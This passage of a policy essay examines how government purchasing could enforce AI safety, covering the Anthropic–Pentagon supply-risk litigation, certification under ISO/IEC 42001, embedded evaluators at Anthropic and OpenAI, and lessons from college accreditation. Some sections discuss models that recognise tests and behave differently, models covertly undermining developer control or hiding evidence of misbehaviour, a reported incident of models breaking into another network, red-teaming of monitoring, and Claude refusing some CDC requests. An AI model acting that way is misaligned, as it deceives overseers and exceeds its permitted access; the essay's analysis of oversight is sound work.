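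Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the same text and its history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's interpretation, a contractor becomes a security risk simply because it is willing and able to enforce a licence restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026) made a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the court had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

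The majority also gave more weight to two incidents that Lin had found unpersuasive. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Katsas wrote that the dispute had nonetheless left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

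That uncertainty is real, since nobody can fully predict what a large language model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so if unpredictability alone justified exclusion, it would justify excluding every developer. The majority's better argument is that an unpredictable model is harder to rely on when its maker also disputes what the customer may do with it.

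The judges also disagreed about notice. The 2018 law lets an agency act first and hear from the supplier afterwards if national security urgently requires it. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that American companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On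 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts and their subcontracts. Lin's judgment still blocks agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban, and she set aside Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they contradict each other about why the Pentagon acted.

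### What the rulings allow in a safety condition

Both courts accepted that the government may refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and her order still allows it to end Anthropic's contracts by lawful means. An agency could therefore require developers to pass a safety test and reject any bidder that refuses to take it.

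Excluding a company because it criticised the test raises a First Amendment problem. Lin relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that the government can't avoid a free-speech claim by targeting a speaker's business relationships. When she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

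An agency would be in a stronger position if it published the requirement before any dispute and had someone other than the contract negotiator judge compliance. Private assessors could help judge compliance. Hegseth set his deadline before anyone had written a risk assessment, which made it easy for Lin to conclude that the reasons came afterwards.

The appeals ruling might also help a future administration that wanted stricter safety standards. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or extract data from it, so it could apply to a developer that protects its models poorly against theft. Officials would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. No court has ruled on this use of the law, which would cover only security weaknesses, not every danger that a safety standard might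 address.

### The value of the Pentagon's business

The award to Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter if the Pentagon spent it evenly. This sum soon became trivial next to Anthropic's fast-growing revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The growth rates in the same report imply revenue of about $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, when Amodei turned down the Pentagon's term.

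| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Largest share from the Pentagon award |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.8% |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | 0.5% |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | 0.15% |

Civilian sales added almost no revenue. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with GSA to offer Claude to all three branches of government for a nominal $1. OpenAI and Google made similar offers. Companies accept such prices to win users and future contracts, so the prices are a poor guide to what the business may be worth later.

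If Anthropic received the full $200 million and kept 20% as profit, eligibility (V) would be worth $40 million, less than the cost (c) of the $50 million safety programme in the earlier examples. The profit margin is an assumption, but even at 25% the profit would only equal the cost. A condition attached to this one contract would have given a frontier developer very little reason to change.

### What the contract figure leaves out

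Anthropic told the court that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Losing even $2 billion, the lowest amount that phrase could mean, would cut profit by $400 million at the same 20% margin, eight times the cost of the safety programme. Anthropic was seeking a court order, so it had a reason to stress the damage, but the government did not rebut the estimate.

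Much of this loss would have come from other companies. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon through partners' platforms, and defence contractors had built Claude into their products. Anthropic expected its revenue from these contractors and other Pentagon-related clients to fall by 50 to 100%. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

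The exclusion also damaged Anthropic's reputation, and it can affect sales that it does not legally cover. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions, and investors asked about them too. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find stopping simpler than proving that Claude played no part in a particular military job.

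A company that loses federal business gets little return on the work it put into security clearances. Anthropic had spent 18 months getting its facility clearance and had also earned high-level cloud security authorisations. Clearances also constrain the government, which can replace a supplier quickly only if a rival is already cleared.

Anthropic's losses are harder to establish. After Trump's order, GSA removed the company's models from the USAi platform, and agencies including the Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told Judge Lin that the government had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Lin's March order restored the status quo within a month, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters.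 That growth shows how little Anthropic depended on the government while the court protected it, but not how it would have fared under the full ban.

The government also wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber capabilities, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. A threat to stop buying a product is less credible when the buyer needs it, which may be one reason Anthropic held out.

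Anthropic's refusal is therefore weak evidence that federal buying power doesn't matter. Dropping two clauses would have taken almost no engineering work, so c came mainly from compromising the company's principles and its standing with staff and customers. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company. It may also have expected the courts to reduce the penalty. It gave way during the negotiations on the other restrictions, which it cared about less.

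The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals. Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", but he was judging a competitor's deal just after losing the Pentagon's business. After Hegseth's January order, any developer signing a new Pentagon AI contract should expect the "any lawful use" term. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, which both supply the Pentagon, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

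### Who decides which way the pressure runs

The government can use its purchasing power to make developers drop safety limits as well as adopt them, and its choice depends on who holds office. Hegseth needed no new law to demand the "any lawful use" term. A successor could just as easily demand safety testing instead, and the next defence secretary could reverse that. Developers that expect the terms to change every few years have less reason to invest in meeting them.

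Tillipman noted that the federal government is its suppliers' largest buyer, writes the rules for its purchases and controls who may compete. No ordinary customer has all three powers. In her view, contracts with individual vendors do little to restrain the government's own use of AI, but they are very effective at making suppliers serve its aims. Contractors rarely walk away and usually fight over the terms instead. Anthropic fought over the terms and also walked away, but most companies have less other revenue to fall back on.

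One reply is that Congress could set the direction by statute. Section 508, the accessibility law, has stayed in force under presidents of both parties, and no official can waive it simply because a new administration dislikes it. An AI statute could likewise make a safety test a condition of every large federal contract.

Such a law would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic unless it also forbade agencies to make suppliers remove specified safeguards. Most proposed standards concern what a model could help criminals or hostile states to do, or whether it might escape control, while Anthropic's two limits concerned what the government could do with Claude. A developer could therefore pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still have to accept "any lawful use" of its model.

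Congress would probably find that rule hardest to pass for the military, where it would matter most. The general White House memo on buying AI already leaves out national security systems, and the appeals court stressed deference to the Pentagon on national security. Broad wording is also a risk. If Henderson and Frazier are right, Hegseth used the 2018 law for a purpose Congress never intended, and two judges still upheld the result.

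Another reply is to have a separate body set the standard, as Tillipman would do with CAISI. This would stop a negotiator from inventing a requirement halfway through a dispute. But CAISI is part of the executive branch, and officials have reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments. A private standard-setter would be harder to direct, though an agency could stop recognising its certificates. Tillipman accepted that CAISI needs statutory backing. Without such backing, either kind of body would keep its influence only while the administration wanted to use its work.

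## The private bodies that assess AI developers today

An agency needs someone who can tell which developers meet a safety standard, regardless of who writes it. Certification firms already check how companies manage AI, under international rules. A few research organisations do the harder work of testing frontier models and their safeguards, but they have no agreed standard to test against. Either kind of organisation could apply to be an assessor in a federal scheme, for instance as a licensed auditor under the Great American AI Act draft.

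### Certifying how a company manages AI

Certifiers mainly use ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for building or using AI. To earn a certificate, a company must write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people and society. It must also keep records, audit itself regularly, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. The company can leave some out if it justifies doing so.

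The company also decides how much risk to accept. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, finds that its disability-claims system wrongly rejects 3% of valid claims. If a responsible manager accepts that rate under written criteria and reviews it every year, Larkfield may well satisfy the standard and hold the same certificate as a rival that cut its rate to 0.5%.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, specifies what certifiers' auditors must know about AI and how to work out the length of an audit. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, which forbids them to advise clients on the systems they certify. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certifiers follow these rules. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

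The company chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier pays its accreditor. Larkfield could therefore look for a lenient certifier unless the accreditor held all certifiers to a similar standard. Firms can also sell certificates without being accredited, so an agency that made ISO/IEC 42001 certification a minimum requirement would need to specify that the certificate come from an accredited certifier.

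Even an accredited certificate gives a buyer very little information about a model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, call it a low bar because it covers a company's processes and documents, not the behaviour of any system in use. Their organisation, Eticas, audits the systems themselves. In one Latin American country, it examined a model that scored 3.9 million children for a child-welfare agency and found that the model in practice detected poverty. A certifier checking the developer's procedures could easily have missed this. Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, but the full report remains unpublished.

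The standard has spread mainly in richer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found minimal uptake in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and most of South and Southeast Asia. In the wider market for checking AI, a British government study counted 524 firms selling such services in 2024, of which 84 specialised in them. But in a survey of self-described algorithm auditors, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit.

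City officials who found vendors' AI factsheets too vague often relied on ISO certificates instead, although none of the main federal AI clauses calls for one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluators will appear once funders require and pay for evaluation. Galdon Clavell's auditing firm, Eticas, would profit from such a rule, but the argument is plausible because few companies pay for audits their customers don't want.

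### Moving evaluators inside the company

Evaluators have usually tested a finished frontier model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, gave three reasons why this is inadequate. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see. Finally, models may recognise that they are being tested. The July accident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's network happened during an internal evaluation, so a test of the finished product would have come too late.

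In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic started first. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it has begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Boero saw the lack of a veto as the main news in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

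Three weeks later Anthropic had used that power heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR freely published its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is fair, but it could justify hiding almost anything important about how a company trains its models.

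METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An agency reading the assessment would know how much was missing but would have to trust METR's judgment about what the missing evidence meant.

On the same day, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. If a contract had depended on staying below that threshold, two well-informed parties with access to much of the same evidence could have disagreed about whether Anthropic was eligible.

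### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on publication, conflicts of interest and conversations with staff. The four organisations have different assignments and different terms for publishing.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on what it can publish |
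|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | AI-driven research and Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic can require redactions, which METR can disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm most of what its staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
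| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI chose the broad subject of each assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its priorities within one selected run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

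The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious one for a safety standard. Transluce can study at least one such model, but it can't publish the results. If that model behaved worse than the models on sale, the public and government customers would not learn this from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which might act on them.

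Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of the work as essential to the agreement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

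Critics considered these terms much weaker than the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint might therefore keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked credible partners and deserved some credit for acting voluntarily.

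Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. In a procurement scheme, though, an agency might award a contract during the delay, so it would need to see the finding before the public did.

These pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of its models, meaning how well their aims match the developer's intentions.

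### Who pays, and who can withdraw access

METR relies on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and workspace.

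Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is closer to an ordinary audit. Anthropic pays Accenture to test its newest models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither source exists yet. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture earns money from many other clients, but it is hard to call independent because so much of its business is tied to Anthropic.

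OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

Funding assessors through donations doesn't solve every problem either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR disclosed those ties itself and has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so the charge that it is too friendly looks overstated. The objection about access is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

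A spending condition could help with this. If a developer had to keep an approved evaluator to stay eligible for contracts, dismissing the evaluator would cost it money. The condition's effect would then depend largely on whether the developer could replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

There may also be too few evaluators. If a dozen frontier developers each needed a team of six, the work would take 72 specialists. Thomas, who designed a self-regulatory body for AI, thought such engineers should earn $1 million a year. At that rate, their pay would total $72 million a year, about as much as METR raised in commitments during its half-year of fundraising. Evaluators with deep access also need strong security. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

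### METR's review of the risk from Anthropic's models

The clearest example of what a frontier evaluator can and can't establish came in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the less severe kinds.

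Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes their agreement less reassuring, because the next model will probably be more capable.

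METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A procurement officer who read only the public report would have had a better impression of the monitoring than METR did.

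METR's review was fairly brief and based entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. METR completed it before the new access terms applied, when Anthropic could still veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic had announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but the certificate was never meant to determine whether a model might be misaligned.

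A pass-or-fail certificate could not convey METR's full opinion. "Probably low risk, on weak evidence" could support a pass, but the agency would not learn that the evidence was weak, which is the more useful part. It might do better to require the full opinion and then decide whether the evidence was strong enough for its intended use.

### Models that suspect a test

Better access won't fully solve the problem of weak evidence, because models may recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Anthropic's August risk report listed as one of its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

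A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. A model might misbehave in 2% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, but never when it does. If it suspected nothing, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would expect about 20 failures. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, only 40 would reveal its normal behaviour. The evaluator would then expect 0.8 failures, and the model would have a 45% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. In a million ordinary tasks that raised no suspicion, it would misbehave about 20,000 times.

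This is a pessimistic case. A model can suspect it is being tested and behave no differently. It might also have the same suspicion during real work, in which case its good behaviour would carry over. The danger is that a model behaves differently in tests than in use, and counting how often it suspects a test doesn't measure that difference.

However, test awareness does weaken a certificate that rests on a clean test result. The model of a supplier's choice in the first section assumed that a developer knows whether it complies, but here the developer may be just as mistaken as the assessor. A larger fine for falsely claiming compliance would therefore do little to reveal the problem. Evidence from real use is more helpful, which is a good reason to want evaluators inside the company. One of the claims Apollo is checking at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developers'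 control during internal use. But such checks need reliable records, and METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

### What an assessor could certify now

Security practice is the easiest part to certify, since the evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested. An assessor can check who can copy a model's weights, look at how the company stores them and hire people to try to steal them. Documentation is nearly as easy to certify. An assessor can confirm that a developer published a safety framework, followed its steps and reported incidents on time, though these checks don't establish whether the framework was any good.

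Particular dangerous capabilities are harder to certify. A model that carries out a difficult cyberattack in a test has shown it can do so, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester used poor prompts, or that the model held back. An accurate certificate would therefore state what the evaluators tried, with which tools and for how long, instead of declaring the capability absent.

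Assessors can also test the monitoring that is supposed to catch misbehaving models. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later in the year a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same with OpenAI's monitoring system. According to METR, the testers found new vulnerabilities both times. A standard could require a developer to catch a minimum share of planted attacks and to fix the flaws that let the others through. Evaluators would have to keep changing the attacks so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

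No assessor can yet certify that a model has no harmful hidden aims or that it will stay under control in every use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a more manageable approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. This gives evaluators something definite to check, but it also lets the developer choose convenient claims unless the standard lists which claims the developer must defend.

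A federal agency could reasonably make security, reporting and monitoring tests a minimum requirement today. Requiring a finding that a model is aligned would be premature, but an evaluator's opinion on alignment could still inform an award if the agency had staff who understood it.

### Whether assessors should pay for their mistakes

One way to keep private assessors careful is to make them pay for harm they failed to prevent. Some scholars cite the failure of the credit-rating agencies in 2008 to argue for a form of strict liability, under which an assessor pays even if it worked carefully. Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that this would suit AI assessors badly. She writes mostly about firms that check compliance with AI laws, such as those on hiring or credit, but her reasoning also applies to frontier evaluators.

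Financial auditors check accounts against rules that both sides know well, whereas AI assessors work with terms that experts still dispute, such as "fairness" and "explainability", and with laws that are new, vague and changing. Much of their work is also prediction. Courts would often judge them by benchmarks that were not settled when they did the work, so some apparent errors would be unavoidable.

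Langenbucher also doubts that reputation gives AI assessors as strong a reason to be rigorous as it is supposed to give auditors. An established auditor risks its reputation if it approves a bad client, but a new firm has no reputation to lose and may win business by certifying companies too generously. Large accounting firms do have reputations, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they assess.

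Another practical objection to strict liability is the size of the possible losses. Suppose an assessor earns $5 million for approving a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion in damage. Under strict liability, its expected bill would be $10 million, twice the fee, however careful it had been. A financially sound firm would refuse the work or charge far more, and the firms still willing to sign might be those with too little money to pay damages. The Great American AI Act draft takes the opposite approach and gives its auditors broad immunity. Liability for negligence would fall between the two, and some scholars already prefer it for financial auditors.

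Langenbucher puts more weight on rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Assessors would have to be accredited and meet independence requirements modelled on those for the European Union's notified bodies, the private firms that certify products there. They would disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a short certificate or score. This would let outsiders compare assessors without seeing clients' secrets. For frontier models, assessors would have to withhold the test questions, or developers could train their models to pass.

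She would also create a body inside the client company, similar to a corporate board's audit committee, to help lawyers, managers and engineers understand the assessor's findings. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has a similar arrangement, because the board committee receives the unredacted findings. Such a committee can press managers to fix a fault that the public may never hear about, but it has no duty to warn a government customer. An agency that wanted the same information would have to require it in the contract.

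## College accreditation and federal student aid

Private evaluators of frontier AI models have been working for only a few years, so there is little evidence of how they would behave if public money depended on their verdicts. Public money has depended on the verdicts of US college accreditors since 1965, because a college needs their approval before its students can use federal aid. Accreditors are private associations, usually nonprofits, that write standards for colleges and judge which ones meet them.

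### How a voluntary review became a condition for aid

Veterans Education Success' *Understanding College Accreditation's Current Weaknesses Through an Historical Lens* (2026) traces accreditation to 1871, when the University of Michigan began reviewing high schools because it had no reliable way to judge their graduates. Similar reviews of colleges began around 1900, partly to separate them from diploma mills. Scholars did most of the reviewing. A college that failed lost standing with other colleges but did not lose public money.

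The federal government came to rely on these reviews after wasting money under the 1944 GI Bill, which paid tuition for veterans of the Second World War with few checks on the schools. Thousands of new trade schools opened to collect the tuition, and some taught very little. When Congress passed a similar law for Korean War veterans in 1952, it told the US commissioner of education to publish a list of reliable accreditors. It also let state agencies approve courses accredited by those on the list. The Higher Education Act of 1965 extended this approach to federal student aid in general.

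Veterans Education Success, an advocacy group for student veterans, thinks accreditation had worked so well until then that policymakers saw no need to build their own system. But once federal aid depended on accreditation, a college that needed it to survive had good reason to hide its weaknesses from reviewers, who relied mostly on what the college told them. By 1991 abuse of student aid was serious enough for a Senate report to call for "drastic reform" in some areas. According to Student Defense's *Putting Taxpayers and Students First*, Congress responded the next year by strengthening accreditors' role as gatekeepers and putting more weight on student outcomes.

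### Who does what, and how much money is involved

*Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes the oversight of colleges. States authorise colleges to operate, accreditors judge the quality of their teaching, and the Education Department recognises accreditors and checks how colleges handle federal aid.

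To get accredited, a college first evaluates itself in writing. Volunteers, mostly from other colleges, then visit and write a confidential report. The accreditor's board, which includes people from member colleges and members of the public, decides whether to accredit the college. Accreditation can last up to ten years. The department reviews each accreditor at least every five years with advice from an 18-member committee. The House, the Senate and the department each appoint six of the committee's members.

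The Higher Education Act lists ten areas in which accreditors must have standards, including student achievement, curricula and finances. However, it forbids the Department of Education to dictate what those standards say or to define success in student achievement. The department must therefore decide whether an accreditor's standards are effective without setting any of its own.

More than 14 million students received over $136 billion in federal aid in fiscal year 2013. Pell Grants (for students from poorer families) and federal loans still provide more than $100 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026).

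Few colleges could replace federal student aid. The law lets a for-profit college get up to 90% of its revenue from federal sources, so one with $20 million in revenue might have only $2 million left if it lost accreditation. The Pentagon award, by comparison, was at most 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. Accreditation also helps students transfer credits and gives employers some assurance about a degree. Hillsdale College in Michigan keeps its accreditation even though it refuses federal student aid.

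### How often accreditors punish colleges

Between October 2009 and March 2014, accreditors sanctioned 621 schools, about 8% of the total. They put 328 on probation and terminated the accreditation of 66, which is slightly less than 1% of schools, or roughly one in 500 each year. More than 80% of the schools that lost accreditation were for-profits, and most terminations and probations went to small for-profits with short courses.

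A low termination rate could mean that most colleges met the standards or that accreditors were lenient. A rate of one in 500 a year comes to about 2% over a ten-year accreditation period. If one college in ten fell short of the standards, and accreditors terminated only those colleges, a failing college would have a 20% chance of losing accreditation in that time. If four in ten fell short, the chance would be 5%.

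For better evidence, GAO compared sanctions with data on the schools. It combined several student outcomes, such as graduation, dropout and loan default rates, into one measure, then compared the weakest quarter of schools with the strongest quarter. It did the same for finances. The table shows whether the weaker schools were more likely to face termination or probation.

| Type of accreditor | Schools with weaker student outcomes | Schools with weaker finances |
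|---|---|---|
| Regional (mostly public and nonprofit colleges) | More likely | More likely |
| National (mostly for-profit schools) | No more likely | More likely |
| All accreditors | No more likely | More likely |

National accreditors often set numerical targets for student outcomes, while regional ones usually let each college define its own. Yet the regional accreditors' sanctions were more closely tied to student outcomes. Numerical targets evidently do little good if accreditors don't punish schools for missing them.

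These results are limited because the official graduation rate leaves out part-time and returning students, and accreditors may rely on figures the department doesn't collect, such as job placement rates. Accreditors can also reject weak applicants or press a college to improve without a formal sanction. GAO's finding still suggests that a student could not take accreditation as a sign of good outcomes, especially at a school with a national accreditor.

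The department made little use of the accreditor sanctions it knew about. Center for American Progress (2019), a liberal think tank, warned that weak federal oversight of accreditors let students spend billions in aid at low-quality schools. GAO recorded that by late 2015, after its report, the department had begun considering sanctions when it chose which schools to investigate. The department also asked Congress to repeal the ban on setting expectations for student achievement, which would have greatly strengthened its oversight.

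### The fall, return and second fall of ACICS

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) mainly accredited for-profit colleges, including ITT Technical Institute and many campuses of Corinthian Colleges, two of the country's largest for-profit chains.

Corinthian was the first to fail, after the Education Department, which was questioning its job placement figures, imposed a 21-day delay on its aid payments in June 2014. The company could not manage three weeks without the money and agreed to sell or close its campuses. It closed the last of them, which had about 16,000 students, in April 2015 and then filed for bankruptcy.

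ACICS found that ITT did not meet its standards but never withdrew ITT's accreditation. The Department of Education cited the finding when it barred ITT from enrolling new students with federal aid. ITT closed less than two weeks later, in September 2016, with roughly 35,000 students.

The department was already considering whether to stop recognizing ACICS itself as an accreditor. Its staff and the advisory committee recommended doing so in June 2016, and Education Secretary John King made the decision final in December. ACICS accredited about 245 institutions at the time. Those institutions had up to 18 months to find a new accreditor before they lost access to aid.

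ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had failed to consider evidence ACICS had submitted. The judge sent the case back to the department. Betsy DeVos, who was secretary by then, restored ACICS's recognition in April while she reviewed the case. In November she concluded that ACICS met or largely met 19 of the 21 criteria in dispute, and gave it a year to comply with the other two.

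In 2020 reporters for USA Today investigated Reagan National University, a South Dakota institution that ACICS had accredited, and found no evidence of students or teachers there. The following year the advisory committee voted 11 to 1 to end ACICS's recognition again. The department did so in June 2021 and rejected the final appeal in August 2022. By then ACICS accredited only 27 institutions, because most of the others had changed accreditor or closed.

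Many former students owed money for courses that had done little for them. In 2022 the department cancelled $5.8 billion in loans for 560,000 people who had attended Corinthian and $3.9 billion for 208,000 who had attended ITT. Taxpayers lost $9.7 billion on loans to students at two chains whose accreditation was supposed to be a sign of quality.

The case shows that an overseer can remove a bad assessor, but removing ACICS took more than six years from the first recommendation to the last appeal. It is less clear whether its colleges improved when they left. Their new accreditors might have demanded changes or accepted the colleges as they were.

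### A penalty too severe to use

Taking away accreditation usually closes a college. Students must then find another college that will accept their credits, and many never finish. Staff lose their jobs, and the government may have to cancel the loans of students who were enrolled. An accreditor can at least postpone this by giving the college another year to improve.

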